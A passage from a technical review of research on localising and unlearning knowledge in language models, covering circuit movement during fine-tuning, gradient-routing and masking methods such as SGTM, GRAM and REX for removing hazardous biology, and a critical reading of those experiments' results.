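If they are right, planted phone numbers could make exact localisation look more useful than it is. A phone number is close to a random string, and a model can lose it without losing anything else. Hazardous virology depends on ordinary biology, so the weights that store it would be more likely to also store knowledge worth keeping. TOFU's answers are ordinary sentences about authors' lives and books, which may be another reason Lee and colleagues found no benefit.

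Synthetic text can also look artificial to the model. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on generated documents to implant facts. It reports that the original Llama model rated documents in many domains as highly synthetic but still updated its beliefs after training on them. This doesn't show whether the model stores such facts in the same way as others.

Ghosal and colleagues also found a problem that knowing the exact location would not solve. They used masks to send the repeated stories to one set of neurons and everything else to another, then removed the first set. The model got worse at predicting new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. Their explanation is that the two sets had adapted to each other, so the general neurons relied on the removed ones, even though the repeated stories had never changed the general neurons.

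LACUNA's oracle may have avoided this because it adjusted the weights gradually while training on the retain set, instead of deleting them. Training on ordinary text had also updated all the weights in LACUNA, so the planted weights must have held some general ability that deleting them would have destroyed.

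## Does a circuit stay in place while the model is trained?

Methods that locate a circuit and then train it assume that the circuit found before training contains the weights that will matter afterwards. Suppose a task runs mainly through attention heads B1 and B2, but unrestricted training would have shifted it to A1 and A2. Freezing everything outside the original circuit also freezes A1 and A2, so training has to proceed without updating them. Retained abilities could also move during training, so a component that looked safe to change might become important to them partway through. CLUE is vulnerable to both kinds of shift.

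The assumption that a circuit stays in place during training has some support. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) takes the circuit that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box, and evaluates the same heads, without adjusting the selection, in three fine-tuned versions of the model. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* builds on such findings with the argument that if fine-tuning often works by strengthening existing circuits, one can update just the components in them.

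Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that such studies mostly used tasks the model could already do. They chose mathematical tasks that models initially did badly on, such as addition and subtraction, where full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.2%. They ran EAP-IG repeatedly during training and found that most components stayed in the circuit, while the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. So whether a circuit stays in place depends partly on whether one counts components or connections.

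### Measuring how a circuit moves

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied most directly whether circuits stay in place during training, in *Navigating by Old Maps*. The team, which includes CLUE's four developers, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on one target task at a time while trying to preserve performance on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. Each circuit component was a single weight matrix, with each attention head's matrices counted separately. They extracted circuits throughout ten passes over the data and computed three measures.

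Circuit distance is how much the importance of the connections has changed since training began. If $I_e(\theta)$ is the effect on the output of patching connection $e$ in a model with weights $\theta$, the distance between the original model and the trained one is

$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_e \left| I_e(\theta) - I_e(\theta') \right|$$

before scaling to make tasks comparable. If three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before training and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after it, the distance is 0.8.

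*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) introduces circuit stability, which measures how much a circuit depends on the examples used to find it, not how it changes over time. The researchers find two circuits in the same model from two random samples of the task's examples, rank all the connections in each, and compute the correlation between the rankings. A low correlation means that the circuit depends heavily on the sample. They score every connection instead of marking it as in or out of the circuit, so the result doesn't depend on a cut-off.

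CLUE represents the target and retained circuits as a logical formula. Circuit conflict is the size of the smallest group of conditions in that formula that can't all hold at once, so a higher number means the two tasks compete more.

### Attention circuits move more

The table shows results for Mistral-7B on two tasks that rely mostly on attention and two that rely more on MLP blocks. In the induction task, the model must complete a surname that appeared earlier in the prompt. FEVER and zsRE test factual knowledge.

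| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that skills, which they associate with attention, move easily during training, while knowledge in MLP blocks is hard to move because those blocks have many more weights. One exception was choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, where the MLP part of the circuit moved slightly more than the attention part. Circuits moved even when the researchers trained the model only on examples it already answered correctly, though less than when they trained it on tasks it was bad at.

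Some of the gap may arise because distance is a sum over connections, and a model has many times more attention matrices than MLP matrices if you count each head separately. But that can't explain why MLP circuits were also more stable, or why attention and the MLPs both moved less on the factual tasks.

Noise is a more serious concern, because some apparent movement would probably show up even if the weights never changed. On the induction and list tasks, attention rankings from two samples of examples correlated at only about 0.6. Analysis settings can matter far more. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that, in one unchanged Llama model, changing how scores are averaged and how activations are replaced reduced a circuit's overlap with the typical circuit to 0.086. Chen and colleagues kept their settings fixed, which should avoid the worst of this, but a distance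 between circuits is hard to interpret without knowing the distance between two circuits found in the same weights.

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits found on one group of inputs did only 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points better on that group than on others. The training method also affects how much a circuit changes. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for adapting a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to science questions. Supervised fine-tuning disrupted the model's attention-head circuits more, but the model also learned the new task faster that way. Chen and colleagues tracked circuits only through supervised fine-tuning.

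### Training the circuit or training random components

If circuits move, training only the original circuit might be no better than training random components. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning Mistral-7B: training every weight, training the 800 components in the circuit, and training 800 random components with the same ratio of attention to MLP matrices.

On arithmetic, training only the circuit worked clearly better than training the whole model, but not substantially better than training random components. The researchers repeated the comparison with nine circuit sizes, from 500 to 4,000 components. Average accuracy on arithmetic was 73.7% for circuits and 73.4% for random components, and on OpenBookQA it was 25.3% and 25.0%. They write that circuits do better at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but the differences are small, and at those sizes the optimiser can change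 nearly 80% of the model's components.

All these models scored no better than guessing on OpenBookQA, so they had apparently lost whatever ability the training was supposed to preserve. The experiment is evidence that choosing the circuit didn't help the model learn arithmetic, but it can hardly show whether the choice reduces collateral damage.

The unlearning experiments are more informative, because the models stayed above chance.

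| To be forgotten | Components trained | Forget efficacy (share of wrong answers) | OpenBookQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |

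For biology, the circuit beat random components by about two points on both measures. Training every weight preserved the most but forgot the least, so we can't tell from these figures whether it was better or worse overall. For induction, the circuit beat random components by less than one point on each measure. Chen and colleagues ran five seeds and describe the variation as narrow, but the table gives only one representative result per condition, so it's hard to know how seriously to take a two-point gap.

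### Is movement the reason?

Chen and colleagues think that localisation finds only some of the components that training will need, so freezing the others forces the model to learn the task through a worse circuit. This would explain why circuits moved further when training was restricted than when it wasn't. They argue that localised unlearning and editing look successful because researchers test them on knowledge, whose circuits hardly move. They call this an "illusion of effectiveness", but "illusion" seems the wrong word, because if the circuits for hazardous biology do stay in place, a map of them made before training is still useful. The evidence for their explanation is also weak, since it rests largely on one task of each kind and a difference of a point or two.

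They tested the idea by fine-tuning the whole model on arithmetic, finding the circuit in the result, and using that circuit instead of the original one to decide which components to train. Accuracy was substantially higher on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA. This is the best evidence that timing matters, but it isn't a practical method, because one has to fine-tune the whole model before knowing which components to train.

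Wang and colleagues had already found something similar. They compared circuits from before and after fine-tuning, picked the five layers whose connections had changed most, and trained the model again with larger adapters (small added matrices that hold the update) in those layers. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy on addition and subtraction was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the larger adapters. Accuracy on number sequences was 92.2%, compared with 81.7%, and the gain on three other tasks was between 0.5 and 2.2 points. The models only had to learn a task, so the results don't show whether this method would protect other abilities.

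Movement can't be the whole explanation, because circuits that moved less weren't consistently better targets. For pronouns, circuits found with EAP moved less than those found with Edge Pruning and led to higher accuracy (91% against 84%). For arithmetic, the EAP circuits also moved less, but accuracy was 73% against 74%. Targeting Lee and colleagues' planted vectors worked no better than targeting random ones, even though the knowledge was known to be in the planted vectors when unlearning began. An optimiser may have many good places to make the same change.

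### Faces, names and MLP layers

The clearest case of a chosen location working better than others comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) taught such models about invented people, then tried to make them forget some of those people without a retain set. They located the knowledge by causal tracing, corrupting the input with a stranger's photograph or name. In LLaVA-1.5, the effects of MLP layers peaked in layers 0 to 5 for names and 7 to 12 for faces.

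They also tested where the knowledge is stored, which causal tracing can't do, by copying weights from the model that had learned about the people into the one that hadn't. Copying only the MLP weights recovered 79% of what copying both the MLP and attention weights did, and copying only the attention weights recovered 58%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the two evidently overlap, but the MLP blocks held more of the knowledge.

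Their method, PAVA, trains only the quarter of MLP layers with the largest tracing effects for faces. It uses NPO to make the model forget, and a second loss to preserve its answers about hair, clothes and background in the same photographs. The table compares locations in Qwen2.5-VL without that second loss. "Facts revealed" is the share of answers that reveal something true.

| Trained | Facts revealed, people to forget | Correct answers, other people |
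|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| Whole language model | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| MLP layers, largest effects | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| MLP layers, middling effects | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| MLP layers, smallest effects | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| MLP layers, random | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention layers near their own peak | 74.0% | 76.5% |

The layers with the largest effects did better than the middling layers and the whole model on both measures, which is good evidence for choosing them. The comparison with random layers is much weaker, because the model in that test had stopped answering anything correctly. A shorter run on the random layers might have stopped at 50% revealed with much less damage. If the two scores had fallen together at a steady rate, the random layers would have kept about 50% at that point, far below 76.8%, but the actual figure could be higher or lower. All the results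 come from a single run.

Tracing four other groups of 25 people selected the same seven layers for three groups and six of the seven for the fourth. PAVA therefore finds a region that the model uses for identities in general, rather than the place where it stores one person's details. A target that coarse may be less likely to go out of date than a list of 800 matrices. Wang and colleagues' finding that components stay in place while connections change also suggests this, but Ko and colleagues' experiments don't test it.

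### Training a circuit for a new language

Nur’aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms are Transferable*, used a circuit to limit forgetting while a model learned something new. Their method, CT-SFT, finds the attention heads that a model uses to classify sentiment in Indonesian, then trains only those heads and the normalisation layers on 25 to 100 examples in a related language, such as Javanese. In the first version of the paper, they reported that training the circuit heads gave better and more reliable results than training random heads when a small Qwen model was trained further in Indonesian itself.

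A revised version tests larger Llama models and includes random heads from outside the circuit in its main comparison across languages. Each random set has as many heads as the circuit, and the scores are averages over four seeds. The last three columns show results for tests in Indonesian.

| Model | Trained | New languages | Sentiment | Emotion | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Circuit heads | 54.4% | 69.5% | 40.2% | 69.3% |
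| 1B | Random heads | 53.6% | 70.3% | 36.1% | 64.3% |
| 1B | All weights | 55.3% | 62.4% | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| 3B | Circuit heads | 58.7% | 77.0% | 36.8% | 68.5% |
| 3B | Random heads | 58.7% | 77.1% | 33.5% | 70.3% |
| 3B | All weights | 60.1% | 71.5% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Training only a few heads, whether or not they belonged to the circuit, prevented scores from collapsing on the emotion and topic tests. In the smaller model, training the circuit's heads raised scores on those tests four to five points above those from training other heads. In the larger model, scores were three points higher on emotion but lower on topic.

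The circuit heads mattered to the models' existing behaviour. Setting them to zero cut the smaller model's accuracy by 35%, compared with 19% for random heads. In the larger model, it cut accuracy by 16%, while zeroing random heads did not reduce it. So the heads that mattered most for the task weren't clearly the best to train. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that heads with no part in the original task can learn new tasks without changing the old circuit.

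### What a fair comparison needs

These experiments differ in more than their conclusions.

| Experiment | Task | Unit chosen | Random control | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Learning skills, unlearning | Weight matrices | Same number, same mix of attention and MLP | Five, one result shown |
| Wang and colleagues | Learning mathematics | Whole layers | Same number of layers | Five, averaged |
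| Ko and colleagues | Unlearning people | MLP layers | Same number of MLP layers | One |
| Nur’aini and colleagues | Learning a language | Attention heads | Same number, outside the circuit | Four, averaged |

The random components have to match the chosen ones in type as well as number. A random draw from all the matrices would mostly pick attention heads, whose matrices are far smaller than an MLP's, so it would train far fewer weights than a circuit rich in MLP blocks. Any difference in results could then come from the number of weights trained. All four experiments control for this reasonably well.

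Random seeds are a weaker point, because a random set of components can do well or badly by chance. Researchers need to repeat both the draw and the training run, and report how much the results vary. One draw isn't enough to establish a difference as small as the two points on hazardous biology.

Unlearning experiments also have to compare methods at equal forgetting, unless one method does better on both forgetting and retention. Ko and colleagues do this in a third model, Qwen3-VL. With 62% of the facts still revealed, PAVA answered 75.1% of questions about other people correctly, compared with 62.1% for NPO on the whole language model. But PAVA used an extra loss as well as selected layers, so the gain can't be attributed to location alone. Training random MLP layers with the same extra loss, and saving the model at many points during training, would separate the two effects. Lee and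 colleagues' technique of blending the original and unlearned weights would trace the same curve of retention against forgetting with less compute.

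## Can training keep the two kinds of knowledge apart, and does that reduce the damage?

Localisation starts with a finished model, so it can't separate biology from general knowledge if the two already share weights. Another approach is to choose, before training, which weights will learn the material that someone may later want to remove. LACUNA did this with masks, planting personal details in known weights. Other researchers have tried to confine a whole subject to a part of the network that they can delete. Researchers can also use the same masks to test whether separation makes ordinary unlearning less damaging.

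### Sending chosen examples to chosen weights

A training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, leaves the prediction alone and masks the backward pass differently for different examples. If $a$ is a layer's output and $m$ is the mask, the network uses

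$$a' = m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but passes no gradient back. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the prediction doesn't change. Where $m$ is 1, the example trains the weights behind that activation as usual. Where $m$ is 0, no learning signal passes back through it.

For unlearning, the team added neurons to some layers of an untrained model. During training, on chosen tokens in forget-set texts, they reduced the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the added neurons did most of the learning. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on retained text to repair the damage.

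They first tried this on a model with 28 million weights and a collection of children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, a fifth of the total. They compared routing with data filtering, which trains a new model without the forget set. When every forget-set story had a label, filtering resisted relearning best. When some labels were missing, routing produced more forgetting than filtering, even after they retrained the models on 64 of the forgotten stories. But the more data they routed, the worse the model became at the stories it was supposed to keep.

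A test on a model with 0.7 billion weights was less convincing. The team routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages, so the deletion alone wasn't selective. A difference appeared only after 32 steps of repair on web pages and some retraining on two of the biology texts, when the loss was 0.18 above its original level for biology and 0.03 above it for web pages. The rest of the network had evidently come to rely on the deleted neurons, much as Ghosal and colleagues saw with repeated stories.

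### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which changes the method in two ways. First, SGTM computes every gradient normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. The original method masks the gradients of activations, which disturbs the learning signal for earlier layers and still lets forget-set text update the next matrix. Second, SGTM trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights.

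In its main experiment, SGTM reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block for the forget set. It treats three kinds of training text differently:

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "forget" | Whole model | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled "retain" | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | All weights |

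After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The second row is meant to stop the general weights from relying on the reserved ones, and it needs only a modest sample of text. In the main experiment, only 10% of the non-biology text was labelled "retain", and the rest was treated as unlabelled.

That experiment used English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens, and a model with 254 million weights. Shilov and colleagues aimed to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text according to Wikipedia's automatic topic classifier. They compared SGTM with two filtered models. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment articles. To make the losses easier to interpret, they estimated how much computing power an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. In the table, 100% means as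 good as the ordinary model.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models beat the ordinary one on general knowledge because they used the same compute to train on more text about general topics. SGTM fell 5% short because of its masks (the paper also gives this figure as 6%).

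Shilov and colleagues emphasise that whenever SGTM and a filtered model were equally good at the retained subjects during training, SGTM was worse at biology, as intended. The evidence for SGTM is weaker in the finished models. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM lowered biology from 5% to 1% but also lowered related subjects from 93% to 62%. A developer who wanted a model that was good at medicine might well prefer the weak filter.

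SGTM's advantage over unlearning a finished model is much clearer. The team fine-tuned every weight on an equal mix of biology and other text until the model was as good at biology as the ordinary one. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after the weak filter, and 350 after either SGTM or the strict filter. SGTM started out slightly worse at general knowledge, which might have slowed its recovery, so the researchers also compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early. In that comparison, SGTM took about as long as the weak filter, but its biology recovered faster at first, which suggests that some of the removal was superficial.

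### Why missing labels do less harm

Labels for hazardous texts are expensive and unreliable. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology texts, but fewer than half of the texts it flags are hazardous. If developers could label every hazardous text, they could simply leave those texts out of training, so the main argument for masks is that they still work when labels are missing.

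Cloud and colleagues explain this by an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples builds features in the reserved weights, and those features also help predict related text that has no label. Since the model already predicts that text fairly well, the remaining error causes little learning of the same thing in other weights.

Suppose the right output for a biology text is 1, and the model's output is $r + g$, where $r$ comes from the reserved weights and $g$ from the general ones. Both start at 0. Labelled texts train only $r$ and raise it to 0.9. The model's error on an unlabelled biology text is then 0.1. With a squared-error loss, $r$ and $g$ have equal gradients, so each rises by 0.05 to correct the error. Deleting the reserved weights leaves only $g$, and the output falls to 0.05. If the developer had filtered out the labelled texts instead, the unlabelled ones would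 have trained $g$ to 1.

This works only if the reserved weights are active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested an older design with two separate modules, one for forget-set text and one for everything else. Unlabelled forget-set stories went to the second module, and deleting the first module made the model better at the forget set unless every forget-set story was labelled.

Absorption can also extend to unlabelled words. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. The output vectors most closely aligned with that dimension were those for "California" and for related but unrouted tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

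Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled material escapes absorption. They trained a 64-million-weight model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the second token count divided by the first, which here gives 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is always 100%, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage was at most 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million weights.

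These models are tiny, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than hazardous biology is from harmless biology. The explanation is also incomplete. Unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English text did, but in the general weights its gradients were almost as large as those from English. That is surprising if the general weights learned almost no Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

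### Several subjects and larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, gives each subject its own small MLP module in every layer, alongside a core MLP that always runs. Text about a subject always trains that subject's module, but trains the rest of the model only part of the time. The developer can then, for example, switch on the virology module for vetted researchers and leave it off for everyone else.

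The main test trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM came close to matching five separately filtered models on both retained and removed subjects, with a fifth of the compute. A simpler method, which trains a model on the general text alone and then adds a small adapter for each subject, also came close. With complete labels, therefore, masks did little to improve removal. GRAM's advantage was that its modules worked well together, whereas the adapters usually interfered with one another when more than one was on.

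With labels on only half the data, GRAM removed subjects much better than filtering or adapters did. Its loss on those subjects matched the ordinary model's after 60% of training, compared with 85% for the other two methods. A model can learn to predict much of a virology paper from general English and other scientific papers, so 60% doesn't necessarily mean poor removal. Roland and colleagues think this general knowledge explains most of a small model's performance on any subject.

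The experiments also covered models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. As size increased, filtering and GRAM both left the model further behind on removed subjects, while performance on retained subjects stayed close to normal. This is the best evidence that the approach could work at larger scales. However, there was only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's score for retained virology departed from the trend at 5 billion weights. The tests also measure prediction loss, which is only a proxy for what someone could do with the model.

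Researchers have also begun applying the idea to behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses examples of misbehaviour detected during reinforcement learning to update only a removable adapter, in models with up to eight billion weights.

### Moving knowledge within a finished model

Training from scratch doesn't help with a model that already exists. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two kinds of knowledge after training, in models with 26 to 35 billion weights. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

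The REX method adds eight experts to every layer. It copies them from the experts that hazardous text activates more often than general text does, and weakens the originals. Training then continues with masks, so that hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the old ones and can't activate the new ones. Two extra losses train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts.

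Deleting the new experts left much of the knowledge behind. In one model, Intern-S2, deleting them after this training lowered accuracy on WMDP biology questions from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%, so the new experts held some of the biology knowledge. But REX also needed a round of RMU on the remaining weights to bring accuracy down to 29.6%.

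Putting the experts back after RMU raised accuracy to 61.9%. Jin and colleagues treat this kind of recovery as evidence that the experts store the hazardous knowledge. However, removing the experts before RMU lowered accuracy by only 15 points, while restoring them after RMU raised it by 32. Some of that gain probably came from the experts compensating for weights that RMU had disrupted, rather than from knowledge stored only in the experts.

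The results for further training look impressive. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, excluding the life-science parts, and measured its accuracy on WMDP biology questions before and after.

| Model | RMU before | RMU after | REX before | REX after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 44.1% | 78.3% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 37.4% | 82.0% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
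| Gemma 4 | 29.2% | 60.8% | 33.6% | 41.3% |

But the REX models kept their removable experts until fine-tuning ended, so the experts could absorb hazardous knowledge as it returned. Someone who downloads the public version won't have those experts. The comparison shows that a developer can keep training a model before release without bringing most of the knowledge back, but it doesn't show how well the released model resists someone else's training.

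When REX removed hazardous biology, most of the damage was in neighbouring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in MMLU accuracy, although they make up only 15% of the questions.

### Does separation make ordinary unlearning less damaging?

In all these experiments, the developers knew which weights to delete. Wybitul and colleagues asked whether separation also helps unlearning methods that work without this information. They kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and changed only the model.

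The researchers trained six models on Wikipedia, each with SGTM's design and 254 million weights. They trained one without the masks and the other five with the masks on for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They never deleted the reserved weights, because they wanted SGTM only to vary entanglement.

To check that it had done so, they took the final-layer activations for a sample of articles and averaged them over each article's tokens. This gave one vector per article, so each subject formed a cloud of points. They compared the clouds with three measures. The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud to the distance between them, so a lower score means better separation. The second measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is

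$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ come from one cloud, $y$ and $y'$ from the other, and $k$ is a similarity that shrinks with distance. If the clouds have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the result is zero. The third, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points on each line would have to move to turn one cloud into the other.

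All three measures showed biology becoming more separate from the other subjects as the share of masked training grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models are closer to two groups than to an evenly spaced series. General and related subjects also separated, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology and general subjects did. The masks treated general and related subjects alike, so in principle the two shouldn't have separated at all. Wybitul and colleagues suspect absorption, since medical articles contain unlabelled biology.

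They then tried to remove biology from every model with three methods: RMU, weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularisation. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss mainly on the tokens that the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The table compares the models with at least 60% masked training to the one with none, at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

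| Method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Slightly lower, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

The related subjects (medicine, chemistry and the environment) are a harder test because none of the methods protected them by training on them. Only weighted gradient ascent showed a clear benefit on these subjects. RMU's fourfold improvement matters less than it sounds, since RMU did very little damage to any of the models. The model with 20% masked training also did about as well under RMU as the most separated models, which doesn't fit the pattern.

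Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that changing the training procedure may have altered more than entanglement. It probably also changed where the knowledge is stored. The masks send biology to one head and 64 neurons per block, so unlearning may be easier because the knowledge is compact, whether or not its representations are separate.

Another is how well the models knew biology to begin with. When Shilov and colleagues used masks throughout training, their model was poor at biology before they deleted anything, about as good as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Wybitul and colleagues reserved the same share of the network. They measured damage from each model's starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may not reflect the same damage in a model that learned the subject well as in one that barely did. They also trained only one model for each setting, and used the five random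 seeds only for unlearning.

The experiment is good evidence that something about this kind of training reduces collateral damage. Entanglement is a plausible explanation, and the agreement of three measures supports it, but the design can't rule out other explanations.

### Evidence from ordinary training

Other researchers have left the model as it is and asked which examples are hardest to remove. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, first found TOFU examples that unlearning removed especially easily or hardly at all, and extracted a circuit for each group. They then scored any other example by comparing its circuit with those two:

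$$\mathrm{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

where $s_E$ and $s_H$ are its similarity to the easy and hard circuits. If these are 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the example should be fairly easy to forget.

Forget sets chosen with this score did differ in difficulty. Across four unlearning methods, the average forgetting score was 57.8 on TOFU's standard forget set, 61.1 on the easy one and 43.7 on the hard one. Average performance on retained data was 66.7, 68.0 and 64.3 in the same order. Easy examples relied on a small group of connections in the early and middle layers, while hard ones used a more varied set, often close to the output.

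Cheng and colleagues suggest that the hard examples are more entangled with other knowledge. But their score doesn't measure entanglement, because it doesn't compare an example's circuit with those of the retained data. A fact could also be hard to remove because it has several backup routes that are used only for that fact. And it isn't surprising that the score predicts the results of later unlearning runs, since its reference examples came from earlier runs on the same dataset.

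Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, changed the training text instead. They fine-tuned models on the same facts about invented people, but some versions put a single fact in each text, while others combined facts to forget and facts to keep in a biographical passage. To remove the facts to forget, they used either gradient ascent or a method that subtracts the weight changes produced by overtraining on those facts. They scored the trade-off so that 0.5 meant the model lost both kinds of fact at the same rate.

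With one fact per text, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. With mixed passages, they fell to about 0.5 in nearly every case, so unlearning was hardly selective. Putting each fact in its own sentence within the passage helped substantially, and removing everything in a passage was easier than removing one fact from it. Unlearning was harder when only the facts to forget had appeared in several paraphrases, and easier when only the retained facts or both kinds had.

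Wu and colleagues suspect that mixed passages lead a model to attach all of a person's facts to the same representation of the name, but they didn't look inside the models to check. They also studied only fine-tuning, so the effect might differ for knowledge a model learned in its original training. The comparison is still well controlled, because the facts and the unlearning methods stayed the same.

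The finding also shows a weakness in training with masks. SGTM labels whole articles, so a biography that mentions both a home address and a career would be labeled entirely as knowledge to forget or entirely as knowledge to keep. Gradient routing can label single tokens, but in their language experiments Cloud and colleagues did this without considering the surrounding words, and they expect context to be essential for some problems.

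### What training can't separate

The main practical limit is that someone has to choose the target in advance. That may be feasible for virology, but not for an address that a person asks a company to delete two years after the model's release. Wu and colleagues point out that one celebrity may want a model to forget family details that another is happy for it to keep. GRAM worked with up to 20 separate topics in a small test on children's stories, far too few to have a module for every possible request. REX allows the target to be chosen later, but it requires more training and gives weaker separation.

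Making deletion cleaner can also make the full model less useful. SGTM's default settings made biology easy to remove partly by making it hard to learn. With looser masks and more reserved neurons, the full model performed as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 70% of the compute, up from 15% with the default settings. After deletion, however, that figure was still 12%, compared with 5% for the weak filter. Removal of any kind also doesn't stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt.

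Some damage would remain even with perfect separation, because some abilities use the knowledge that the developer wants to remove. The model trained with the weak filter gives a rough estimate of this damage, because it never saw the biology articles and so had nothing to separate. It was still 7% worse on medicine, chemistry and the environment, while SGTM was 38% worse. Part of the difference may come from imprecise masks, and part from the loss of biology that the model would otherwise have learned from medical articles. The second part would occur even if the masks worked as intended, because medicine depends on biology.
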